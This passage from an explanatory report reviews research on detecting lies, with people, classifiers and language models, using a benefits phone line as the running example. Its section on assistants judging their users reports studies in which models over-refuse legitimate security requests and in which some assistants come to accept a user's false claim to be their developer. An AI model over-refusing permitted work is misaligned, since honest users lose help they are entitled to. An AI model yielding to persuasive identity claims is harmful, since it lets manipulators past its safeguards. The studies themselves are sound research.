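Wrong labels can instead make a classifier look less accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of statements, but researchers have mislabelled 10% of them at random. It will agree with the labels on 74% of statements, because it is marked wrong for some correct answers and right for a few incorrect ones. So the real limit could be below 70% if the datasets inflate measured accuracy, or above 75% if wrong labels reduce it. The best-supported claim is only that a more advanced model trained on the same kind of data is unlikely to help much.

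Loconte and colleagues propose combining the existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and training a general deception model on it. That would work only if lies about different subjects have something in common. Velutharambath and colleagues' results suggest they may not, although a larger collection with checked labels would be a good way to test this.

### Compared with what?

Loconte and colleagues also call computational methods the best available way to detect lies from words. They argue that classifiers beat unaided people, roughly match the manual methods, and can process far more statements than a trained assessor. Classifiers can also be retrained as new examples arrive.

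People average about 54% accuracy, and classifiers did better in several studies where both judged the same statements. The comparison is only partly fair, because a classifier has usually been trained on hundreds of labelled examples of exactly the kind of statement in the test, including any accidental clues, while the human judges have seen none. In Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, the accidental clues probably account for much of the classifier's lead.

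Speed also helps only if most of the people flagged are lying, and in the example of 10,000 callers, about 94% of those flagged were honest. Giving a person the final say may not solve this, since Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate classifier's decisions worse.

Some researchers accept that opaque models are hard to justify in settings such as courts and fraud prevention. When a complex model is only slightly more accurate, they would choose a simpler one based on psychological theory, because people can examine how it reaches its judgments. They also suggest having software pick out features of a statement without deciding whether the speaker is lying. On a benefits phone line, for example, a program could list the names, dates and places a caller mentions for staff to check.

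## Language models asked whether a person is lying

Classifiers like those in the previous section need hundreds of labelled examples, but a language model can judge a transcript without any. Anyone can paste one in, ask whether the speaker is lying, and get an answer with reasons. The text from which these models learned presumably includes plenty of folklore about shifty liars and much of the psychology that contradicts it, so they could plausibly be better or worse than people at detecting lies. Research on this question has only begun. Of the 3,653 results that Loconte and colleagues combined, 511 came from tests of large language models, in just 12 reports. In most tests so far, the models have repeated the failures of older methods.

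### Early models called almost everything true

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models, varying the wording of the question. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time. They called 59% to 64% of the statements true, while the models called 67% to 99% of them true.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the extreme case. In scores reprinted in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), it correctly classified 99.75% of the truths but only 1.05% of the lies when the question was neutral. If it judged the 10,000 callers from the earlier example, of whom 2% are deceiving, it would classify 97.8% of them correctly but flag only 2 of the 200 deceivers, along with about 25 honest people.

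The wording of the question greatly affected GPT-3.5's judgments. When it was told that half of the statements were lies, it called only 66.7% of the statements true, and its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 61.3%. The model therefore had some ability to tell lies from truths, but with the neutral question its threshold for calling a statement a lie was so high that it detected almost none of the lies.

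Barkett and colleagues asked eight models to judge the same 200 hotel reviews, using three wordings of the question. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, called 59% of the reviews true on average, compared with 71% for ordinary models. But under the neutral wording, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of reviews true and its ordinary model V3 only 60%. The best result was 74.5% accuracy, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 when the prompt raised the possibility of deception. Under the other two wordings, o3 was right 67% of the time.

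That is well above the human average of 54%, but it is the best result from 24 combinations of model and wording, each tested on only 200 reviews, so luck could account for several points. The reviews also have the flaw described in the previous section, since the fake and genuine ones came from different groups of people. They have been public since 2011, so the models' training text may have included some of them along with their labels.

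Velutharambath and colleagues prompted a language model on older datasets, in addition to training classifiers. On two of the datasets, the simplest prompt produced about 51% accuracy and caught under 3% of the lies. On one of these, a set of opinions, accuracy rose to 75.6% when the model was shown labelled statements similar to the one it was judging. On the other, accuracy never passed about 54% with detailed instructions or examples, and it fell below chance, to between 41% and 48%, when the model was asked to reason step by step.

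### A bias that depends on the subject

Truth bias is not a fixed property of language models. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which they showed recordings of people to one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In some recordings, students denied cheating in a trivia game. In others, people described their friends, truthfully or not.

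When people talked about friends, the model called 71.7% of the statements true. Its accuracy on these statements was 57.7% in the published article by Markowitz and Levine, its best result in the study. When students denied cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a summary from Markowitz's university, reports that in one of the experiments the model correctly judged 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths, so it flagged 80.5% of the honest students, nearly the same share as of the cheats.

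Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that the model did worse than chance on longer interviews, with about 42.7% accuracy on interviews averaging a little over two minutes. People judge these longer interviews with more than 70% accuracy. Telling the model to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student sometimes changed how often it judged people to be lying, but didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

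The same model's accuracy fell to 15.9% in an experiment where lies were as rare as they are in everyday life. When nearly everyone is honest, accuracy is roughly the share of honest people judged truthful, so 15.9% means the model wrongly accused more than five in six of them. GPT-3.5 would score very well on the same test only because it hardly ever accuses anyone.

It is unclear why the subject matters so much. One guess is that in the stories and court reports from which a model learns, a person who denies something in an interview has usually done it. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, the model would work badly on the phone line, because an interview about an undeclared partner is more like a cheating interview than a chat about friends. At the rates Higley gives, the model would flag 172 of the 200 deceivers and 7,889 of the 9,800 honest callers. About 2.1% of its flags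 would be correct, compared with 2% if callers were picked at random.

### Transcripts, sound and video

The models might need more information than a short clip and a question. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the input, which included transcripts, audio, video, written summaries of the video, and up to ten labelled examples. It used three datasets, including the hotel reviews and trial clips from the previous section. The third, the Miami University Deception Detection Database, contains 320 videos in which 80 people each describe someone they like and someone they dislike, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite.

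The table shows the best accuracy of each kind of system.

| System | Trial clips | Miami statements | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model shown only the video, without fine-tuning | 52.1% | 50.3% | – |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Language model fine-tuned on transcripts | 75.2% | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| Smaller network trained for the task | 83.5% | 67.9% | 90.5% |

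Without fine-tuning, models judging from the video did no better than chance. Fine-tuning one of them raised its accuracy only to 57.9% on the trial clips and 52.2% on the Miami statements. Miah and colleagues found that another model fluently described the woman in one trial clip as calm and making "minimal hand gestures", although the clip's annotations list complex hand movements, raised eyebrows and repeated nods. Part of the reason for these poor results is that one of the video models was built to sample two frames a second, while the smaller networks received ten.

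The researchers suggest that the smaller networks did well on the trial clips because they picked up micro-expressions. The clips are weak evidence for that because their labels came from verdicts. Some people also appear in both truthful and deceptive clips, and a network could have learned to recognise faces unless the researchers kept each person's clips together when they divided the data.

The Miami column is more informative, because everyone talked about the same subject and the experimenters decided who lied. GPT-4o scored 55.7% there even when given examples, which is close to the human average. Training on the dataset raised scores by about 11 or 12 points.

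GPT-4o's 74.5% on the hotel reviews also looks less impressive because the examples it was given revealed much of the answer. The researchers chose the ten examples most similar to each review, whatever their labels. The paid writers' reviews resemble one another, so about seven of the ten examples chosen for a fake review were also fake.

Miah and colleagues also asked the models to explain their verdicts. This rarely improved accuracy and lowered it on the trial clips, but the explanations show what the models treated as signs of lying:

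- Vagueness. When Meta's Llama 3.1 mentioned vagueness in a Miami statement, it always called the statement deceptive. It did so 16 times and was wrong 11 times.
- Lack of detail. In a sample of 86 hotel reviews where Llama's explanation mentioned specific detail, it called all 67 that lacked detail deceptive, and 13 of those were genuine. It called the other 19 truthful, and 7 of those were fake.
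- Hesitation. The models often treated "um" and "uh" as signs of lying, in honest speakers as well as dishonest ones.
- Warmth. They tended to take strong emotion as a sign of honesty, yet in the Miami statements they frequently labelled real affection as deceptive.

Some of these cues are reasonable, and detail is one of the better ones in laboratory studies. But applying a weak cue as a rule produces many false accusations, especially against people who speak vaguely, pause a lot or write short reviews.

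One attempt to get better test material uses Werewolf, a party game in which some players have to hide their roles, so a record of the game shows whose statements were false. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested leading models on videos of such games and reported "substantial limitations". Another paper with the same main title labelled 2,360 utterances according to what the speaker knew at that moment, with a separate label for guesses, questions and opinions. That label is an improvement, since most other tests require every statement to be judged true or false. However, lying is an accepted part of Werewolf, and players don't face serious consequences such as losing their income.

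### Seven theories and one level of skill

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (August 2026), Markowitz and Levine tested the idea that language models judge deception badly because they rely on folklore, and would do better if given the research. They chose seven theories of deception, including leakage, the four-factor theory, the verifiability approach and truth-default theory, and asked the researchers closest to each one for its most important publications.

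The experiment worked as follows.

1. The researchers split the 50 publications into 5,808 short passages and stored them by theory.
2. They took 700 statements from five published datasets: the hotel reviews, the Miami statements, the trial transcripts and two sets of interviews in which students denied cheating.
3. For each statement and theory, a search program found the six passages that best matched the statement.
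4. A language model received a summary of the theory's principles, the six passages and the statement, and had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive".
5. The same model also judged the statement with the summary but without the passages.

Doing this with four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) gave 700 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 39,200 judgments. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the passages made almost no difference (54.5% with them, 54.6% without). Accuracy varied modestly with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the effect on truth bias was large. The models called 32.2% of the statements true when working from the verifiability approach and 88.1% when working from truth-default theory.

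Even the accuracy figures slightly overstate the models' ability. Of the 700 statements, 416 were truthful and 284 deceptive, so calling them all truthful would have been right 59.4% of the time, a higher accuracy than any of the seven theories achieved.

The researchers conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had no useful evidence, but gave them no new evidence. The Miami statements show this most clearly. These are the results without the passages for four of the theories.

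| Theory in the prompt | Called true | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 17.6% | 84.8% | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| Details and complications | 40.5% | 61.3% | 57.8% | 51.7% |
| Leakage | 66.1% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| Truth-default theory | 91.1% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 50.6% |

The better a model can tell who is lying, the larger the gap between the share of lies it flags and the share of truths it flags. That gap is a few percentage points in every row. As the prompt gets more suspicious, both shares rise together, as they would from lowering the threshold on a single, nearly useless test.

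The bell-curve model from earlier makes this more precise. It gives the effect size d for any pair of rates:

d = Φ⁻¹(share of lies flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of truths flagged)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Better information raises d, but a change of threshold alone does not affect it. On the Miami statements, d stays between 0.08 and 0.19 for all seven theories. On the hotel reviews, it stays between about 0.9 and 1.3, even though the share of reviews that the models called true ranges from 50% to 98%. On the larger of the two sets of cheating interviews, d is around zero. The pattern is less clear on the trial transcripts, where d ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, but even there d is nearly the same for truth-default theory and the verifiability approach, the most trusting and the most suspicious of the seven.

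On the larger set of cheating interviews, accuracy without the passages ranged from 32% to 74% depending on the theory. Truth-default theory scored highest because it led the models to call more people honest, not because it helped them detect cheats. In that set, 94 of the 112 students were telling the truth, so calling all of them honest would have scored 84%.

When people describe a friend, a model that follows the verifiability approach flags most of them as deceptive, probably because they rarely offer details that someone could check, whether or not they mean what they say. A model that follows truth-default theory flags hardly anyone, probably because it starts from a presumption of honesty.

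At the rates for all the datasets combined, a system that screened the 10,000 callers using truth-default theory would flag 26 deceivers and 1,107 honest people, so 2.3% of its flags would be correct. Using the verifiability approach, it would flag 157 deceivers and 5,939 honest people, and 2.6% of its flags would be correct. Whoever writes the system's instructions would therefore decide, perhaps without realising it, whether it flags about 1,100 honest callers or nearly 6,000.

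The study has some limits. Every prompt contained a summary of some theory, so the researchers did not measure how the models would have judged without one. All the material was text, which puts theories about faces and voices at a disadvantage. One of the researchers, Levine, devised truth-default theory, although he took no part in building the systems or calculating the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four models, but its accuracy may only reflect that trusting people works well when most of the statements are true.

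The models separated lies from truths only on the datasets with known defects, namely reviews from different sources and trial clips labelled by verdict. They could hardly do so on the two larger datasets where experimenters controlled who lied or knew who had cheated.

### Reading a model's activations

The best evidence against that pessimistic picture also comes from the Miami statements. In August 2026, a blogger who writes as philosophybear got far higher accuracy from the transcripts by using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer as it processes a text, instead of asking it questions. The blogger ran each transcript through Ministral-3-8B, a small model that only predicts the next word, and averaged the activations of its middle layer over all the words, which turned each statement into 4,096 numbers. A simple statistical model then learned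 which weights on those numbers best separated lies from truths.

One participant's data contained a mistake, which left 318 usable statements. Observers who had watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. The blogger's method had three versions, each with more information than the one before.

The statistical model labelled each statement separately, with one version for statements of liking and another for statements of disliking. It trained on seven-eighths of the speakers, labelled the statements of the remaining eighth, and repeated this until it had covered every speaker. It labelled 238 of the 318 statements correctly, or 74.8%.

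The model compared two statements by the same person, either both positive or both negative, and picked the one more likely to be a lie. It got 139 of 159 pairs right, or 87.4%.

When the model judged a speaker's two positive statements, it also received the same speaker's two negative statements, labelled to show which was the lie, and vice versa. This let it take account of how that person's lies differ from their truths. It judged 149 of 158 pairs correctly (94.3%).

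Much of the rise from 74.8% to 87.4% comes from the task being easier, since the test picks the lie out of a pair instead of judging a single statement. Under the bell-curve model, a test that gets 74.8% of single statements right has a d of about 1.3, and it would pick the lie out of a pair Φ(d/√2) of the time, or 83%. Comparing two statements from the same person may have added the other four or five points, though with 159 pairs that difference could also be chance.

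The paired version also depends on knowing that exactly one of the two statements is a lie. A caller who told the truth both times would still have one of her statements labeled a lie. The blogger argues that investigators often have a similar comparison, because they know whether some of a person's earlier statements were true. That is fair for a long investigation of one person, but much less so for a stranger's phone call.

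The 94.3% result should be treated with the most caution. Each participant talked about only two people, so a false statement of liking and a true statement of dislike were about the same disliked person. If the system could recognise that both statements described the same person, the labels on one pair would reveal the answer for the other. The blogger tried to match such statements using the activations and did no better than chance (21 of 79 speakers, against about 26 expected), but still calls the result provisional.

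### Hidden feelings

The blogger doesn't think that the method detects lying. If the statistical model had learned some general mark of dishonesty, a version trained on positive statements should have worked, at least a little, on negative ones. Instead it did significantly worse than chance. The activations seemed to arrange the statements along a single line according to how warm they were:

true liking → pretended liking → pretended dislike → true dislike

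Someone who pretends to like a person sounds a bit less warm than someone who means it, and someone who pretends to dislike a person sounds a bit less harsh. The lie is therefore the cooler statement in a positive pair and the warmer one in a negative pair, so a rule learned on one kind fails on the other. Using this method to judge honesty requires first identifying which feeling the speaker is claiming.

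That reading fits the evidence well, and it limits what the result means for other kinds of deception. A claimant who falsely says she lives alone, for example, isn't hiding how she feels about living alone. The blogger's ordinary word-counting classifier scored 55% on a different dataset, in which people hid lies inside mostly true accounts. The same kind of classifier reached 67.3% on single Miami statements. Those statements are unusually easy to classify because everyone talks about the same thing, so they have fewer irrelevant differences.

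The blogger worries about privacy. A government could use a tool that measured how people really feel about an official or an institution from their words, even if the tool could never catch a benefit cheat. The evidence so far covers feelings about acquaintances and depends on many labelled examples of the same form, but a tool that works only on feelings could still do a great deal of harm.

The method may also work better for some groups than for others. In the paired version it correctly judged 74 of 80 pairs from women and 65 of 79 from men, and 73 of 79 from white speakers and 66 of 80 from black speakers. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a large gap. In the single-statement version it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the honest statements, at similar rates for each group.

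### A current model on the same pairs

The blogger also gave the pairs to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a frontier reasoning model, and asked it directly which statements were lies. It got 110 of 159 right, or 69.2%. The blogger takes this as a sign that a model's activations can contain an answer that the model can't give when asked. That is possible, but the comparison is uneven, because the statistical model had trained on labelled Miami statements and ChatGPT had seen no examples. Plain word counts, with the same training, reached 76.7% on pairs, which suggests that labelled examples matter at least as much as access to activations.

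Under the bell-curve model, 69.2% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements, give or take roughly five points. That is probably better than the people who watched the videos, and better than the roughly 50% to 58% that older models scored on statements about friends without fine-tuning. It would not help the phone line much, because at 64% accuracy on both liars and truth-tellers, about 3.5% of the flags would be correct.

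ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most capable models in any of these tests. None of the tests includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. These models may well do better, as o3 did better than GPT-3.5. A useful test would measure d on statements like the Miami ones, because a higher score on hotel reviews or a different truth bias would show very little. But the transcripts may contain too little information for any model to do much better without examples from the same speakers.

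### Assistants judging their own users

Chat assistants also often have to decide whether to believe a user. For example, someone who asks how a piece of malware works may say that she defends networks for a living. If the assistant refuses to answer, it may be treating an honest person as a liar, so refusals of honest requests count as false positives.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often language models refuse legitimate requests, using 2,390 real ones from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

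The models refused students' requests more often when the students truthfully said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defending role, and 11.6% of those that mentioned neither. They refused half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of permission. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a statement of permission may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such statements with people who are trying to trick them.

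The second explanation has some logic. If people with bad intentions claim permission twice as often as honest people do, the claim doubles the odds that a user is lying. But if only 1 user in 100 has bad intentions, about 98 in 100 of the people who make the claim are still honest. The students' figures imply that only about 6% of their requests, roughly 140, mentioned permission, so the result is based on about 30 refusals.

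Students might mention permission mainly when they are asking for something that sounds dangerous, so the danger could explain the refusals. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the permission, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they reworded only the refused requests, as their description suggests, some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the requests that the models had already accepted were not tried again and so could not be refused.

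Refusing a request isn't quite the same as judging that the person is lying. An assistant might refuse anyone who asks for information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The data contain no attackers, so they can't be used to measure how many liars the refusals stopped. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, and they counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested whether five assistants would accept a user's false claim to have helped develop them. All five rejected the claim at first. As the conversation went on, Qwen, Mistral and Llama came to accept it without outside evidence, while Claude and ChatGPT kept saying they couldn't verify it. Qwen and Mistral said that the accepted identity gave the user no extra access. No real developer took part, so the study doesn't measure how often assistants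 wrongly doubt a true claim. It appears to rest on one conversation with each assistant.

Between them, the two studies describe assistants that can accept a false claim about identity if the conversation is persuasive enough and can turn away people who make true claims in the wrong vocabulary. The studies tested different models on different claims, so nobody yet knows whether one assistant makes both mistakes. A test of this would give the same models true and false versions of the same claim and count both mistakes.

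*Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates users who have a harmless purpose, are refused, and then truthfully explain why they are asking. The simulated users push back and clarify in many different orders. This can show whether an honest explanation ever leads an assistant to reverse its refusal. Testing whether the assistant can tell honest explanations from deceptive ones would also require a matching set of simulated users with harmful purposes and equally good explanations.

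In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used language models for mental health support said they felt insulted and watched when a model treated an honest question as risky and refused to answer it. They understood why the safeguards exist, but wanted a chance to explain what they had meant before the model shut down the conversation.

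## Experiments in which the judge has facts to check

Most of the judges described so far, human and machine, had only what a speaker said and how they said it. People who catch a lie in daily life usually have other evidence, such as a bank statement, a remark from a friend or a confession.

### How people find out about lies

In 2002 Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had detected it. The students had detected only 22 of the 194 lies (11%) from the liar's behaviour at the time. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, combined this result with later samples totalling 118 people, including police officers. Overall, people mentioned behaviour for about 16% of the lies they had discovered, and other information, such as documents, third parties and confessions, for about 84%.

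Behaviour plays a larger part in suspecting a lie than in discovering one. In one of the studies, people who recalled a lie they had only suspected mentioned behaviour in 43% to 54% of cases, compared with 1% to 5% for lies they had discovered. An odd answer may lead someone to check a bank statement and find out whether the answer was a lie.

These figures probably overstate the role of evidence. People can be sure they caught a lie only if something confirmed it, so the question favours lies that left proof. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, also got a less clear-cut result from 70 students. When asked how lies can be detected in general, all 26 students in one group mentioned behaviour and 19% mentioned other information. When the same students described a lie they had detected, 81% mentioned behaviour and 73% mentioned other information.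 Evidence matters more than people believe, but its exact share is uncertain.

### Background knowledge

Blair, Levine and Shaw tested the value of outside information in experiments published in 2010. Some judges learned what people normally do, or could do, in the situation a speaker described. Others read background on the case, such as a preliminary investigation report, and then judged a suspect's denial. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports that these judges were significantly more accurate than judges without the information. In *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (Social Science Space, 2015), Levine puts accuracy with useful context at up to 75% and cites a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned their own campus.

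Giving judges the facts did not always make them more accurate. In the first of the 2010 experiments, judges who learned what was normal did no better than the others. In a later experiment, judges with this information improved after the researchers motivated them and pointed out which facts mattered and why.

Extra information can also make a judge too suspicious. In *Beyond 50%* (O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues, 2024), adults judged interviews with children, some of whom an adult might have coached. Background on the event and on possible coaching improved the judgments, but specific details of the coaching led the adults to call too many children liars. In a second study, 100 adults received simpler information about coaching. The bias disappeared, and accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above chance.

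*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes cues from content to explain why context helps. The number of details in a story is a cue, and judging the content means asking whether each detail makes sense given everything else the judge knows. Levine's example is an article that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Only a reader who knows the research would find that figure implausible, because results so far below chance are very rare. A story about irregular shifts might seem odd to a judge, or a language model, that knows nothing about the job. Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before they interview.

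### Knowing who has a reason to lie

Bond and colleagues gave judges a different kind of fact, the speaker's incentive. They recorded 32 students describing a school course that each had named as a favourite or least favourite. The students had just spent 15 dull minutes watching a clock. Each could claim to like or dislike the course, but one answer meant another 15 minutes watching the clock. All 32 gave the answer that avoided this, which for half of them was a lie.

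Three groups of students, 244 in all, then judged the recordings.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The incentive, then the description with sound | 99.1% |
| Only the description, with sound | 58.4% |
| Only the incentive | 97.3% and 97.4% (two experiments) |
| Only the description, without sound | 50.6% |
| The incentive, then the description without sound | 76.5% |

Judges who knew the incentive practically had the answer, because in this experiment it predicted every lie. Few incentives outside a laboratory do that. Bond and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for murder, who has a strong motive to deny the crime whether or not he committed it. Similarly, if people who live alone receive more money in benefits, every caller to the benefits phone line gains by saying that she lives alone, so the incentive doesn't separate liars from honest callers.

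In the last row of the table, judges who knew the speakers' incentives were about 97% accurate. Their accuracy fell to 76.5% when they then watched silent video, which gave them no useful information. With the video, they called 29% of the truth-tellers liars, although those speakers had nothing to gain by lying. Accuracy didn't fall when judges could hear the speakers, so the result may not apply to phone calls. It is still a reason to test whether staff who have a relevant record do better without a voice score beside it.

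### Asking questions

An interviewer can also get new facts by asking for them. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on this, and *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes how the experiments were done.

1. Students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers.
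2. The researcher left the room, which gave them a chance to look at the answers.
3. An expert interrogator questioned each student about how they knew the answers, how someone might have cheated and what their partner would say. The expert in the first experiment also said that cheating for money would be less serious than sabotaging the study.

In the first experiment, 4 of 33 students cheated, and the expert identified all of them. In the second, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, and cheating had occurred in 40 cases. The agents were right about whether it had occurred 97.8% of the time.

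Nearly all of this accuracy came from confessions. All four cheats in the first experiment confessed, and in the second the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases. Someone who believed every student who didn't confess would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%. The agents did a little better, and another 34 students who watched a sample of the recordings did about the same, at 93.6%. In the first experiment, the students who watched recordings were 79.1% accurate according to the article's abstract and 92.7% according to Jarrett.

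There were no false confessions, but only 78 of the interviews were cases where nobody had cheated, so the real rate of false confessions could be as high as about 4%. The interviews were also short and about a quiz. An honest person questioned for longer about their income might be more likely to confess falsely.

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe a person after hearing someone question them but are no better at telling whether the person is lying. He told Medical Xpress (2014) that bad questions can reduce accuracy to below chance and make honest people appear guilty. A phone system that asked every caller a few scripted follow-up questions might therefore detect lies no better than one that asked none.

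### Holding back a fact

In the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer who already knows something about a person lets them commit to an account before revealing that knowledge. On the benefits phone line, it might work like this.

1. Before the call, a member of staff finds a record of a second adult at the caller's address.
2. She asks the caller to describe the household and doesn't mention the record.
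3. She asks about innocent explanations, such as a lodger who has left or a relative who uses the address for post.
4. Only then does she reveal the record and ask the caller to explain it.

If she had started with the record, a dishonest caller could have fitted the story to it.

In these experiments, some participants usually commit a mock crime while others do something similar but legal, and all of them try to convince an interviewer that they are innocent. An early example, *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2005), had 58 suspects and 116 observers. *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) compared revealing evidence early, late and in steps. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects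 contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. According to the review, small studies may have inflated some of the effects.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* compares contradictions of evidence with other kinds of inconsistency, using 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The last column below converts its effect sizes to accuracy with the bell-curve model.

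| Where the inconsistency appears | Effect size | Accuracy in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| Between a person's repeated statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 58% |
| Between a statement and the evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

Liars repeated their stories about as consistently as truth-tellers did. Brennen and Magnussen advise concluding that a person is lying if they contradict their own earlier statements or other evidence. These results support checking statements against other evidence much more than checking them against earlier statements. Software that searched old calls for discrepancies would mostly find ordinary variation in honest memory.

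At 75% accuracy, contradicting the evidence is hardly a better signal on its own than the average text classifier's score, so nearly all the callers it flagged would still be honest. The 75% is a rough figure because many honest people contradict nothing, which makes the bell-curve model a poor fit. More importantly, a contradiction gives staff something specific to investigate, unlike a classifier's score. Innocent participants also contradicted the evidence in these experiments, and Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to follow up, not as proof of guilt.

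Late disclosure could be unfair to people who make honest mistakes. An innocent suspect in a mock crime describes something she has just done, but a benefit claimant may have forgotten that her son is still registered at her address. If the interviewer mentioned the record early, she could correct herself. Otherwise, her lapse of memory would go on her file as a contradiction. The experiments were designed to expose guilty people, so they provide little evidence about this harm.

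### Language models with more to go on

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that strategic interviewing is expensive to use widely because it needs a one-to-one conversation, and Brennen and Magnussen consider it unsuitable for screening airport passengers. A language model might remove that obstacle, since it could question thousands of people and read every relevant record.

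The tests in the previous section don't show whether having facts to check would help. Markowitz and Levine point out in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that their models had no access to evidence or confessions, which are the two best ways to detect deception according to Levine's truth-default theory.

*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) used records of 20 games of Avalon, in which players secretly belong to a good or an evil side and both sides have reasons to lie. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 2,384 messages, 82% of them honest, first each on its own and then with all the earlier messages from the same game. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, and the researchers conclude that the history helps.

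Most of that gain came from a change in the model's threshold for calling a message a lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on honest messages and on lies, rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. The two measures imply that the model flagged about 74% of the lies and 70% of the honest messages as lies without the history, and 26% and 21% with it. The effect size d rose only from about 0.12 to 0.16. Calling every message honest would have been 82% accurate.

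The history contained only what the players had said, and some of them were lying, so the result doesn't show that facts are useless to a language model. Clay and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hazra and Majumder in which language models compared contestants' statements with an objective truth to work out who was honest. That study is a fairer test of fact-checking, though a contestant's story is much easier to check than a caller's claims about their household.

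A convincing experiment would give a model true and false accounts from real claimants, together with the records that staff would have. It would compare the model's accuracy with the records, without them, and with records that contained known mistakes. It would also measure the effect of letting the model ask follow-up questions.

### Errors that remain when a system checks claims

A system that checks claims against records can still accuse honest people, but for different reasons than a system that judges how people speak. Suppose it checks the 10,000 callers, 200 of whom are deceiving, with the following invented figures.

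| Reason the claim and the record disagree | Callers |
|---|---|
| The caller is lying (the records expose 60% of the 200) | 120 |
| The caller is honestly mistaken (4% of honest callers) | 392 |
| The caller is right and the record is wrong (3% of honest callers) | 294 |
| Total | 806 |

The claim is false in 512 of the 806 cases (64%), but the caller is lying in only 120 (15%). The system could therefore be fairly good at finding false claims even if most of the callers it flagged were honest. If staff took "the claim is false" to mean "the caller is lying", that mistake would cause most of the false accusations.

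People who move often or change jobs are more likely to have out-of-date files, so errors in records will affect them more. Some records contain earlier judgments instead of facts. A file might show fraud because a claimant once failed to supply a document, as in the Department for Work and Pensions' statistics, and a system that checked her next claim against that file would repeat the old suspicion.

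The system would also miss 80 of the deceivers, because the records don't cover what they lied about. It can't catch someone who misleads with true statements either, and people who know which records the service holds can lie about things those records don't cover. Adding a judgment of voice or wording to find these people would bring back the false positives that checking was supposed to avoid.

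Claim-checking has a large advantage for an honest caller because she can contest the result. If the service tells her that its records show a second adult at her address, she can produce a tenancy agreement or explain that her son has moved out. She has no comparable way to answer a score that rates her voice as deceptive. But she can only contest a record if the service tells her what it contains and lets her reply before stopping her payments.

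## Experiments on what people do with a machine's verdict

A flag from a voice score or a mismatched record usually goes to a staff member, who decides whether to believe the caller. Services present this as a protection against the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested how people use such machine judgments, mostly in online experiments, and the results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a lie-detection program made people more willing to accuse others of lying, while in two others, people rejected many of the program's correct judgments.

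### Judges who could buy a verdict

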